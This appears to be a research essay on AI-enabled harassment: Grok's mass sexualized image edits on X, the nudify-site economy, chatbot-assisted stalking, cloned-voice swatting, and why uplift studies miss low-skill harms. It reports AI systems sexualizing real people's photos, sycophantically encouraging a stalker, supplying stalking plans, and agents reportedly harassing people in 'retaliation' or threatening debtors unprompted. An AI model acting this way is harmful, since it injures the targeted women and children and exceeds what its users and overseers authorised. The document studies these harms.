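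In late December 2025, users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis. On December 31, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and January 8, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times got these totals from a company that collects posts on X.

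The two main estimates of how many of the images were sexual come from the journalists and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X. The journalists ran 525,000 images through one AI model that looked for women and another that judged whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women. CCDH used a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these, or 65%, were sexualized, which scales up to about three million images. CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days.

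Neither figure is a count of victims, because some women appeared in many pictures and some users, like Musk, altered photos of themselves. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't look at the original photos or the requests, or try to determine who had consented. CCDH also counted swimwear and underwear as sexual, so a large share of the three million may have been much milder than a nudify site's output.

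CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't support 23,000 as a minimum, and some of the images CCDH classed as sexualized may not be illegal. Even 19,000 images in eleven days is more than twice the number that IWF analysts confirmed from all AI tools in all of 2025, although the IWF uses a stricter definition.

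### What a built-in audience added

People had been able to make sexualized images with nudify tools for years before Grok, but Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told the journalists that none of those tools had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. In nine days, Grok's account posted about 40 times as many sexualized images of women as the MrDeepFakes forum had videos at its peak, although a still picture of a woman in a bikini takes far less work to make than a pornographic video.

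It's hard to say how much of the surge came from the tool and how much from the attention it received. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported in the first days of January that Grok's picture-editing feature was new, and Musk's posts and the press coverage came at nearly the same time. Imitation probably also contributed. Every request was public, so anyone who saw one could copy its wording, and ISD found threads in which each request was more vulgar than the last. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CNN's website, where hostile comments tended to attract more hostile comments.

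Because the abuse was public, it also reached the victim. A man who uses a nudify site in private might never show anyone the picture, but a reply on X appears under the woman's own photo, where she and her followers can see it. On January 5, one woman responded that she had never given permission and demanded that the account delete the picture. Someone who wanted to humiliate her may have found her response rewarding.

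X also benefited from the crowd, intentionally or not. On January 6, its head of product announced that engagement over four days that month had been the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### How the company and the regulators responded

X at first put the responsibility on its users, with a spokesperson telling reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. On January 8 the company limited image generation on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On January 14 it said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also promised to stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, as PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in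 places where it’s illegal* reported.

The restrictions had gaps. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that anyone with the direct address could still open the removed ones.

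Users kept asking Grok to alter pictures of women after it stopped complying. ISD searched X for requests to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 posted between November 2025 and April 2026, most of them from late December to January 11. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. The decline suggests many people lost interest once they stopped getting pictures, though fading press coverage may explain some of it.

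Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok within days, but regulators elsewhere have been much slower to reach conclusions. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case on January 12. As of the October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open and Ofcom had not found X in breach of its duties. It had narrowed the inquiry to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom also can't investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation.

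The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved in early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks its service creates, and Vergnolle, who studied X's three annual reports, found that none of them mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its service a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was part of X's service, or at least closely tied to it, and so belonged in the reports. That seems right to me, because users were making and posting the pictures without leaving X. Omitting Grok is also a simpler failure than the ones in the AI companies' frameworks, because X already had a legal duty to look for this sort of harm and left out the tool that caused it.

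### The nudify business

Specialist tools for making sexual deepfakes have become a fairly ordinary online business, and most sexual deepfakes don't come from famous chatbots. In March 2026 ISD found 181 websites that turn a real person's photo into a sexual image or video. Together they had an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month over the winter, and the biggest had more than nine million. In 2023 Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in one month.

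The market has probably grown, but the two totals can't show by how much, because ISD looked at five times as many sites and included face-swap and clothes-changing tools that some people use innocently. A person who visits three sites is also counted three times, and many visitors presumably leave without making a picture.

Prices are low enough for a teenager to afford. Sites typically give away one to five pictures, then charge between ten cents and a dollar per picture or sell subscriptions for $10 to $20 a month. Some sell credits as "gems" or "desires", according to Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika report on how these companies advertise and earn money.

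Patane traced a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated, that posted more than 74,000 messages advertising a single nudify service between April 2025 and February 2026. On Facebook, four networks of pages ran ads for such services, using words like "spicy" or "naughty" instead of "undress" to get past moderation. Promoters also planted advertising documents on the websites of universities and state agencies so that the documents would rank highly in search results.

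Some of this effort may be wasted. The busiest accounts in the X network got almost no engagement, and social media and display ads together brought in only about 6% of visits to the ten most popular sites. More than half of visits came from people going directly to the sites, and another quarter came from ordinary searches. Still, 6% amounts to about ten million visits, since the ten sites received 161 million in three months.

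Grok also helped advertise nudify services. Patane found cases where X users asked which app had made a picture and Grok replied with names and links. When ISD asked six chatbots for a list of such apps, all of them refused, including Grok. A direct request in a test may be easier for a chatbot to detect than a casual question under a photo.

Revenue is harder to establish than traffic. One service advertises that it has paid $2.6 million to affiliates, people who earn a share of the sales they bring in. Their share is at most 40%, so if the claim is true, their customers spent at least $6.5 million. But the service makes this claim to recruit more affiliates, and Patane couldn't verify it. ISD also cites a January 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found around a hundred listings in Apple's and Google's app stores for apps that could undress women.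 The apps had earned $117 million from 705 million downloads. Many of those downloads must have been for ordinary photo editing, so the $117 million doesn't measure the size of the nudify market.

### Sellers want money, and most users don't

An economic threat model treats the offender as a business that operates as long as it earns more than it spends. This model fits the sellers well. They reword their ads when Meta starts removing them, keep spare web addresses, and route card payments through cryptocurrency companies so banks are less likely to notice. ISD also found that many of the 181 sites belong to the same operators, and that about three-quarters rely on one of two companies to deliver their pages. Others could raise the costs of running such a business.

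Price and effort still influence users who make no money from these images, much as they would influence a customer buying on a whim. The number of these images on X fell sharply when the company began charging for the feature, which suggests that many users weren't willing to pay even a modest subscription to undress a stranger. Some may also have been deterred because payment ties an account to a real name.

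Some people also supply the images without wanting money. On the message board 4chan, users post photos of women they know and ask others, known as "wizards", to undress them. Some wizards have told other users that they do it for the admiration. They often use free software on their own computers, so there is no payment for a bank to block. Certain nudify services also give free credits to people who promote them, so a boy who wanted one picture can end up helping to sell the service without earning money.

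The sellers' revenue is also a poor measure of how much harm they do. If a site charges a dollar a picture and its users humiliate a thousand girls with one picture of each, it takes in $1,000. A fraudster with a cloned voice could hope to get far more than that from one phone call.

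## How are chatbots, cloned voices and AI agents used to harass people?

Plenty of AI-assisted harassment involves no sexual images. People have made recordings in which voice actors seem to read out their own home addresses, built chatbots that posed as a real woman and invited strangers to her house, and used synthetic voices in hoax calls to the emergency services. All of these build on older kinds of abuse, since stalkers could already open accounts in their victims' names and hoax callers could use their own voices.

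Impersonation is the best-documented way that AI has added to harassment. There is also some evidence that chatbots encourage stalkers, though it's hard to say how much difference this makes. The evidence is weakest for AI that floods a victim with abusive messages, and for agents that harass people without human direction.

### Sixteen entries in a table

In *Generative AI Misuse*, an early attempt to count AI misuse, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Google collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They sorted the cases by tactic and apparent goal. About 6% involved harassment, compared with 27% for influencing public opinion, 21% for making money from products or services, and 18% for fraud.

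The 6% represents very few cases. It is 16 of the 249 entries in a table where one case could be counted under several tactics. Twelve of the 16 concern sexual images of adults or children, which leaves four for all other kinds of harassment combined. Those four show that people were already using AI to harass others in other ways, but they are too few to estimate how often.

Sorting entries by the offender's goal also makes harassment look rarer. Another 11 entries concern sexual images of adults made for profit, so they count as money-making instead of harassment. The women pictured may have felt just as humiliated as the women in the harassment entries.

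The voice actors' case is among the few that don't involve sexual images. Somebody generated clips of the actors apparently reading out their own addresses and shared them online. Doxxing, or publishing a person's address to expose them to harassment, is much older than AI. The cloned voice adds mockery, and it probably feels more threatening to people who earn their living by speaking. Marchal and colleagues call this seemingly new but rarely observed. They also cite high school students who faked a clip of their principal making racist threats against Black students, which could frighten the students as well as harm the principal.

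### Why private abuse is hard to count

Journalists tend to report sensational cases, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, and few people other than the victim would find most harassment sensational. A woman who gets fifty cruel messages from a former boyfriend can't easily tell whether a chatbot wrote them, and even if she could, such a case would rarely make the news.

AI companies don't necessarily review the chatbot conversations they have access to. A technology worker interviewed for *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women, said his company treats what users type as private. It scans for child sexual abuse material, but no software flags other violations for his team to review. If this is common, many companies wouldn't know how often people use their chatbots for harassment.

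More recent records have similar gaps. The AI Incident Database has one entry, *Incident 1506*, for a man who stalked 11 women, so the number of entries can understate the number of victims. The entry relies on the U.S. Justice Department and its charging documents, so it probably exists only because he was prosecuted. Companies' misuse reports could fill some of the gaps, but Neves found that the published ones have concentrated on cybercriminals.

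Companies do catch some stalkers. Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI to a 25-year-old former financial analyst who had used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of his ex-girlfriend. The man received eight years' probation. He pleaded guilty in a stalking case, according to Colton (2026) in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, so the plea doesn't establish that he would have carried out the plan. A system that catches a murder plan may well miss a request to make a message more hurtful, which is much harder to recognise.

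Marchal and colleagues suggest that companies share anonymised records of misuse, as airlines in the United States share safety data. This would help with abuse that companies notice, but not much with models that people run on their own computers.

### The British study of chatbots and violence against women

From November 2025 to March 2026, McGlynn and colleagues mapped how chatbots contribute to violence against women and girls. They reviewed research, company policies and law, interviewed 15 people from support organisations, technology and regulation, and discussed a draft with a wider group. They relied on published testimony and organisations that help victims because they couldn't interview victims safely in the time available.

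McGlynn and colleagues searched the literature and found 2,345 studies that might be relevant. After excluding those on other subjects, such as general gender bias or people insulting chatbots, they had 12 academic studies and four reports from other organisations. Of the 12 academic studies, only five were peer-reviewed, half concerned the companion chatbot Replika, and one described its subject as violence against women. McGlynn and colleagues call this "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers don't recognise the abuse as a kind of harm and so don't study it.

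The small number suggests neglect, but it also depends on what the search covered. The terms were mostly about chatbots and virtual assistants, so the search could miss research on image generators, which includes much of the work on abuse of women. The search also ended in January 2026.

The study sorts the abuse into four overlapping categories:

| Category | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
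| Chatbot-driven | Starts the abuse without particular prompting | A companion chatbot sends its user unwanted sexual messages |
| Chatbot-enabled | Helps a user to abuse somebody else | A chatbot gives a man advice on stalking his former partner |
| Chatbot-simulated | Takes part in an abusive fictional scene | A user and a chatbot act out a rape |
| Chatbot-normalising | Excuses or approves of abuse | A chatbot agrees with a user who insults women |

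Only chatbot-enabled abuse fits the usual misuse threat model, in which a person uses a tool to harm someone else. In chatbot-driven abuse, the victim may be the user, and it's possible that nobody intended the harm. McGlynn and colleagues point out that these victims may often be men, because men are the main users of companion chatbots. A simulated scene may have no real victim. McGlynn and colleagues worry that such scenes let users rehearse abuse and become used to it. This is possible, but transcripts of the scenes can't show what users do afterwards.

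The strongest evidence is for chatbot-enabled abuse, and it includes a criminal conviction. In tests, Grok gave detailed plans to investigators posing as would-be stalkers, and chatbots gave staff at Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, advice on harassing people anonymously. These tests show that the help was available, but not how many stalkers have used it. In a UN survey, nearly a quarter of women in public life said they had experienced AI-assisted online violence. That figure isn't specific to chatbots, and women in public life probably receive more abuse than most.

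McGlynn and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that chatbot-enabled abuse is "markedly more dangerous" than older forms of technology-enabled abuse because the advice is personal, detailed and encouraging. Nobody has compared stalkers who use chatbots with stalkers who don't, and they accept that search engines offer much of the same information about grooming children. Their study does show that a chatbot can be quicker and can fit its advice to a particular victim, which might matter a good deal to someone who would otherwise give up.

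Some of this information also protects people. A woman who fears her former partner may need to know how stalkers find their victims so she can make a safety plan. McGlynn and colleagues think chatbots should probably direct her to a support service instead. But Refuge told them chatbots already send its helpline many people it isn't set up to help.

### Chatbots that posed as the victim

James Florence, a Massachusetts man, pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse images. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he tormented more than a dozen women he knew, using over 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. Much of the abuse involved fake sexual images. He also programmed at least three chatbots with one woman's name, picture and personal details. The chatbots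 held sexually explicit conversations with strangers and gave them ways to contact or find her.

McGlynn and colleagues report that one chatbot suggested to users that they come over, and strangers then pulled into the woman's driveway and parked outside her house. The chatbots' information included her husband's name and workplace and the date of her mother's death. Some of the visitors may have believed that she had invited them. A threat model for this kind of abuse therefore has to include people who frighten the victim without meaning any harm.

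Florence did something similar to another victim without a chatbot, which gives a rough idea of what the technology added. He wrote a false profile describing her supposed sexual preferences, posted her home address and invited strangers to get in touch. Doubtful readers of a written profile might lose interest unless Florence answered their questions himself, whereas a chatbot can reply to many people at any hour, and personal details make it more convincing. It is unclear whether the chatbot brought more strangers than the written profile did.

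The chatbots also put some distance between Florence and the abuse, because he didn't have to write each invitation and other people made the visits. That distance could make such abuse easier to excuse, much as players in the money-burning experiments destroyed more when chance might have been to blame, though Florence had been harassing women since as early as 2008 and doesn't seem to have needed an excuse. He was also an IT professional who had spent ten years at a research laboratory, so his case shows what AI adds for a skilled and persistent offender, but not whether it creates new offenders.

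Many of his victims still receive threatening messages from strangers who saw what he posted, even though he is now in custody. This can happen without AI, because a home address or a picture can circulate for years after an arrest.

### A stalker's "best friend"

Brett Dadig of Pennsylvania used a chatbot for advice and encouragement. He harassed and threatened 11 women in several states between May and November 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. He pleaded guilty in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison that October, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

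Those facts are settled, but the chatbot's role is less certain. Prosecutors described it in the indictment, relying largely on what Dadig had said on his podcast. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". By this account, ChatGPT encouraged him to continue the podcast because "haters" would help him make money from it. It also suggested that he might meet his future wife at a gym, at a time when he was stalking women who worked at gyms. The Justice Department's announcement of his guilty plea attributed the detail about the chatbot to the indictment, so the plea doesn't establish exactly what ChatGPT wrote or whether it changed what he did.

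ChatGPT may not have started the behaviour. According to the indictment, several Pittsburgh gyms had already banned Dadig for harassing women in the summer of 2024, almost a year before the earliest conduct in the charges. But encouragement can make an existing habit worse. In terms of male peer support theory, a chatbot available at any hour could take the place of approving friends for a man whose own friends have stopped agreeing with him.

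This risk depends partly on how readily a model agrees with its user, which researchers call sycophancy. Court Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model with a known sycophancy problem, in August 2025 but restored it almost immediately because so many users objected. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to keep a chatbot sycophantic, even though this can encourage a stalker who uses it.

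Dadig isn't the only example. McGlynn and colleagues cite an investigation by the news site Futurism that identified at least ten cases where chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, reinforced a user's fixation on a real person. Some of the users went on to harass, stalk or abuse that person. How common this is can't be estimated from ten cases among roughly a billion users, and people with a fixation may seek out a chatbot that agrees with them. The chatbots gave these users approval, and none of them needed to be taught anything. A search for dangerous information can easily miss that approval.

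### Cloned voices and hoax emergency calls

Swatting means reporting a fake emergency, such as a shooting, so that armed police rush to somebody's home. A man named Szabo ran online groups from Romania, and his group had moved from trolling to swatting by late 2020. U.S. prosecutors wrote that hoax calls and bomb threats "offered much more entertainment value" because they often had a visible effect in the real world, WDBO reports. The harm to the victim was part of the attraction, or at least did not deter the group.

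Alan Filion, an associate of Szabo's, made about 375 swatting calls. He pleaded guilty to four counts of making threats, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of 'Swatting' Calls*, and received a four-year sentence at 18. His case shows how much disruption one teenager can cause, but his conviction isn't evidence of what AI contributed, because the offence doesn't depend on whose voice makes the threat.

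AI now seems to be making swatting calls more believable. Diaz (2026), in *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers*, reports that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects. A frightened voice or gunfire in the background could make a call harder to dismiss. A synthetic voice could also let a teenager pass for an adult, and an offender who never speaks leaves no recording of his own voice. The use of synthetic voices is documented, but it's less clear whether they have led more people to start swatting or police to fall for a larger share of the calls.

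Even a small improvement could matter, because the caller only has to convince a dispatcher that the emergency might be real. If only one in twenty calls about a shooting were real, ignoring them all would still be a terrible policy.

### Volume and tailoring

One person could also use AI to send a victim thousands of messages, each written to hurt her in particular. Before chatbots, a harasser who wanted that many different messages needed a lot of time or many helpers. A chatbot can write them in minutes, and if they come from many accounts, the victim may think hundreds of people hate her.

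The early data show little harassment of this kind. In the table by Marchal and colleagues, the use of AI to produce or spread content at scale appears 34 times, mostly for profit, fraud or politics. Networks of fake personas appear 31 times, and attacks tailored to their targets appear five times. None of these entries is for harassment, and the one example of mass-produced hate is in a separate category. The data stop in March 2024 and come from media reports, which would miss private messages, so the zeros are weak evidence that nobody was using AI this way.

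There is now better evidence that AI helps people tailor harassment to a victim than that it helps them produce more of it. Florence gave his chatbots intimate facts about one woman's life. McGlynn and colleagues describe tests in which Grok used public information about a student athlete to make a stalking plan more specific. Of the two examples, only Florence's involved an actual stalker, and he had to supply the facts himself.

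A flood of messages also has practical limits. Platforms can detect when hundreds of new accounts write to the same person, and a victim can restrict who contacts her. A single message that mentions her mother's death may be harder to filter and hurt more. A harasser who knows his victim may therefore find AI less useful for sending many messages than for writing a few personal ones.

### When an agent does the harassing

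An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions, such as browsing websites or sending messages with little supervision. Harassment by an agent could mean either that a person told it to torment somebody, or that it put pressure on somebody while carrying out an ordinary task.

If a man tells an AI agent to send his former girlfriend a cruel message every morning, he is the offender and the agent is his tool. Florence's chatbots came close to this because they ran without him, but they only replied to people who had started a conversation. An agent could contact people first, detect that the victim had blocked an account and try another way of reaching her. The man could set it up in one angry evening and never have to decide to continue. This may be the most worrying difference from older harassment, because the messages could continue after his anger faded, as anger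 usually does, but the prospect is still mostly hypothetical.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect an unpaid bill, and the agent threatens to tell the debtor's employer about the debt without being asked to. The threat is a means of getting the money, so the harm is instrumental even if the messages seem spiteful. There is no malicious user to ban, and making the act less enjoyable would accomplish nothing. The developer would need to test how the model behaves when a person obstructs its task.

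McGlynn and colleagues write that AI agents have already begun to harass individuals as "retaliation" without a direct human order. They mention this in only one sentence and treat the subject as outside their project, so their paper is weak evidence of how often it happens. The word "retaliation" also suggests that the agents feel resentment, which the messages alone can't establish. A model trained on human arguments could write a vindictive message after a rejection because people in those arguments often do.

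Some cases will fall between harassment that a user specifies and harassment that an agent chooses on its own. A user might tell an agent to "make her answer me" and let it choose how. If the agent threatens her, he has caused the harassment without specifying it, and can tell himself that he never asked for threats. An instruction this vague would be hard to classify under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers extortion only when a model acts autonomously. The victim can't tell from the messages she receives whether the agent acted autonomously. The instructions and the agent's records might show this, but normally only the user and the company have them.

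## Can uplift measure a harm that needs little skill?

A typical uplift study tests whether people do better at a harmful task with an AI model. This is informative when the task is hard. When nearly everyone can already do it, the study will find hardly any uplift, even if the model leads many more people to do it.

The size of this gap depends on what was stopping people before and whether they already had another tool. Uplift can be defined broadly enough to include a harm that is attempted more often but no more successfully, but published studies have mostly measured how well people perform.

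### How an uplift study works

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three conditions: people attempting the task with ordinary resources such as web search, the AI system attempting it alone, and people attempting it with the AI system's help. The AI-only condition shows whether people contributed anything themselves or just passed on the model's answer.

The result, U, is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. If people score 60 points with the model and 30 without it, U is 2, and a U of 1 means the model didn't help. If nobody can do the task without AI, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability.

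They list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, all on weapons or hacking. In one by Anthropic, people who used Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons scored 2.5 times as high as people without it. OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to creating biological threats and found a U of 1.15, which was not statistically significant. In another study, teams planning bioweapons attacks did slightly worse with AI (U = 0.94), but with only 15 teams, the difference could easily be due to chance.

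Even a clear improvement in written plans may not carry over to laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. But a trial with 153 people found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of laboratory work. This gap matters less for a fake nude, because making the image is nearly all the offender has to do.

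Researchers also try to keep participants from underusing the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews with people who know these studies. Many had seen participants use the AI less than researchers expected. Most thought that participants in a safety test should have some training in such tools or already know how to use them. The standard also advises evaluators to reduce any friction the study itself adds.

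That is good advice for estimating what a determined attacker could do. But everyone in such a study has agreed to attempt the task, usually because a researcher asked them to. Their scores can't show how many people would have attempted it on their own, or how many would have given up when they found that the tool required an account.

### Easy tasks leave no room for improvement

When performance means the share of people who succeed, a high success rate without AI limits how large U can be. If 95 out of 100 people succeed without AI, a perfect tool can raise that only to 100, which gives a U of about 1.05. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher, and suggest designing studies to detect it reliably. On this measure, U can reach 5 only if at most 20% of people succeed without AI. Nearly anyone can write a cruel message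 to someone they know, so no chatbot could produce a U close to 5 for that task.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that most existing safety tests are too easy to show uplift, because a web search or a weak model without safeguards can solve them. They therefore built a test from questions that weak models get wrong. This makes sense for biology, where the hard questions are the ones that hold an attacker back. But a test built this way leaves out cruel messages and fake nudes, which can do a lot of harm even though weak models can already produce them.

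The answer also depends on what counts as performance. Vaccaro and colleagues allow measures such as the number of items a person processes per minute. Suppose a practised user of photo-editing software takes 20 minutes to make a convincing fake, and a nudify tool takes 20 seconds. If both methods work 98% of the time, U is 1 when measured by success rate and 60 when measured by speed.

Both figures would be correct, and a company could honestly publish either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term for this sort of reason. The label doesn't specify how researchers designed the study, what quantity they estimated, or even whether the AI helped or hindered.

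### Marginal risk and intimate images

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, start from a broader question. They ask how much risk society faces from open models, which anyone can download and run, beyond the risk from closed models or older technology. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
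2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They used these steps to check seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found gaps in all but one, a study of AI-made child sexual abuse images. Graphika's 2023 report on nudify services showed that open models were driving the services' growth, but it didn't compare open models with closed models or Photoshop, or examine existing defenses.

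Kapoor and colleagues then applied the method to two harms. They judged in February 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. AI hacking has advanced a great deal since then. For intimate images made without consent, they found "considerable marginal risk".

Kapoor and colleagues knew that people had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and that a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women with older AI techniques. But once somebody had adapted an open model to depict a particular person and shared it, people with no expertise could use it much more easily than Photoshop. Many open models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to stop them from spreading, and more feasible to crack down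 on versions made specifically for this abuse.

This is good evidence that marginal risk can capture a harm that needs little skill. Kapoor and colleagues needed to show only that open models made the abuse easier and that people had already used them to make vast numbers of images, not that the models had given anyone a rare ability. But their analysis was preliminary, and "considerable" could mean that a model increased the abuse by a quarter or tenfold.

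### A simple model of who decides to act

A small mathematical model with invented numbers can illustrate how a tool might multiply the number of offenders without changing their success rate.

Someone who wants money has a reason to act when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. Suppose a fraud would bring in $20,000, works 2% of the time, and costs $500 in time and equipment per attempt. Each attempt brings in $400 on average, which is less than it costs, so the fraudster doesn't try. If a cloned voice raises the chance of success to 4%, the average rises to $800 and he goes ahead. A study of success rates would measure the change that led him to act.

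If an expressive offender almost always succeeds, his chance of success hardly affects whether he acts. He acts when his enjoyment, b, exceeds a total barrier, c, made up of effort, expected punishment and moral reluctance. The pupil with the fake nude might weigh his friends' laughter against the evening's work, the risk of suspension and some discomfort about hurting his classmate.

Suppose the enjoyment b that each of a million people would get from such an act follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Most would enjoy it a little or hardly at all, and a few would enjoy it a lot. The share whose enjoyment exceeds the barrier c is e^(−c), where e is about 2.718.

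If c is 5, about 0.67% of people act, or 6,700 out of the million. Suppose effort accounts for 3.1 of the 5, and a new tool cuts it to 0.1. The barrier falls to 2 and the share rises to 13.5%, or 135,000 people. The number of offenders has gone up twentyfold, but each attempt is still almost certain to succeed. A study that compared success with and without the tool would therefore find a U of about 1.

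In this model, people's cruelty stays the same, but nearly 130,000 who would always have enjoyed the act a little now find it easy enough to do.

The fraudster is also sensitive to cost. If a tool had cut his expenses from $500 to $300 and left his 2% chance of success unchanged, he would have gone ahead, and a study of success rates would have missed the reason. Such a study can therefore miss a tool's effect on any act that takes little money or effort to attempt and is easy to complete, whatever the motive. This probably happens more often with expressive harms, because the offender may count a laugh from his friends as success. Few people will also work hard for a joke, though a fraudster may be willing to do so for $20,000.

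### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The twentyfold rise depends on effort having been most of the barrier, and on nobody having a similar tool already. Changing those assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| Assumption | Barrier before and after | People who act before | People who act after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort was most of the barrier | 5 to 2 | 6,700 | 135,000 | 20 times |
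| Effort was a small part of it | 5 to 4.1 | 6,700 | 16,600 | 2.5 times |
| Everyone already had a free substitute | 2.2 to 2 | 111,000 | 135,000 | 22% more |
| Half the people had a free substitute | 2.2 or 5, to 2 | 59,000 | 135,000 | 2.3 times |

In the second row, effort made up only 1 of the 5, and the tool cuts it to 0.1. Most people who refrain would do so because they think the act is wrong or fear getting caught, and a faster tool doesn't change that. This is plausible for the worst harms. A chatbot that drafts messages removes only a small part of what stops most people from coercing a child into hurting herself. Effort was probably a larger part of the barrier to faking a classmate's picture, but nobody seems to have measured how large.

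A tool could also change parts of the barrier other than effort. Some of the men interviewed in Australia excused themselves by saying that AI had made it so easy, or that the picture was just a joke. If a tool cut effort by 0.9 and made such excuses convincing enough to cut moral reluctance by 1, the barrier would fall from 5 to 3.1 and about 45,000 people would act, nearly seven times as many as before. A tool could also raise the barrier if it required an account in the user's real name, which would make punishment more likely.

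The size of the rise also depends on how enjoyment is distributed. With an exponential distribution, very few people enjoy the act enough to overcome a barrier of 5, so an easier tool can bring in many more. If the average enjoyment is still 1 but there are more enthusiasts, so that the share who act is 1/(1 + c)², lowering the barrier c from 5 to 2 raises the number from about 28,000 to 111,000, which is a fourfold rise instead of a twentyfold one. A large hidden effect is possible in this model, but only data on real people could show how large it is.

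### Does a free substitute make a new tool harmless?

Developers can argue that their own product adds little because people who want to abuse somebody can already do it with one of the many free models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 15 million downloads of models that imitate real people, and each downloaded copy can produce any number of pictures. Of the more than 2,000 models that the study examined closely, 96% targeted women.

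The third row of the table represents this argument. The free substitute has already lowered the barrier to 2.2, so a slightly more convenient tool adds only 22%. If the developer withdrew its tool, most of the abuse would continue.

But a 22% increase can still add many offenders. In the model it adds about 24,500, which is over three times the total before any of the tools existed. Small increases also compound. If 15 tools appeared one after another and each lowered the barrier by 0.2, each would add 22% to the number of offenders. Together they would lower the barrier from 5 to 2 and increase the number twentyfold, even though every developer could truthfully report that its own tool had made a modest difference.

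The argument also assumes that everyone who might use the new tool already has the substitute. In the fourth row, half the people know about a free tool, and the other half don't know about it or would never look for one. A new tool inside an app that they all use more than doubles the number of offenders. It has little effect on those who already had a tool, but it leads many of the others to offend.

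Something like this may have happened with Grok. Nudify sites already had tens of millions of visits a month when X introduced one-click picture editing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok then produced an average of 190 sexualized images a minute for 11 days. Many of these images were fairly mild, and some users may have switched from other tools, but existing sites are unlikely to have already reached everyone willing to make such pictures.

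Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call the substitute argument the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They point out that many people who make these images are minors with little technical skill, whom a little extra trouble may deter. They also compare the problem with piracy, citing a study which found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, although determined people could still find free copies. People who download films may differ from people who humiliate classmates, but the comparison shows that some people won't use a substitute even when one is available.

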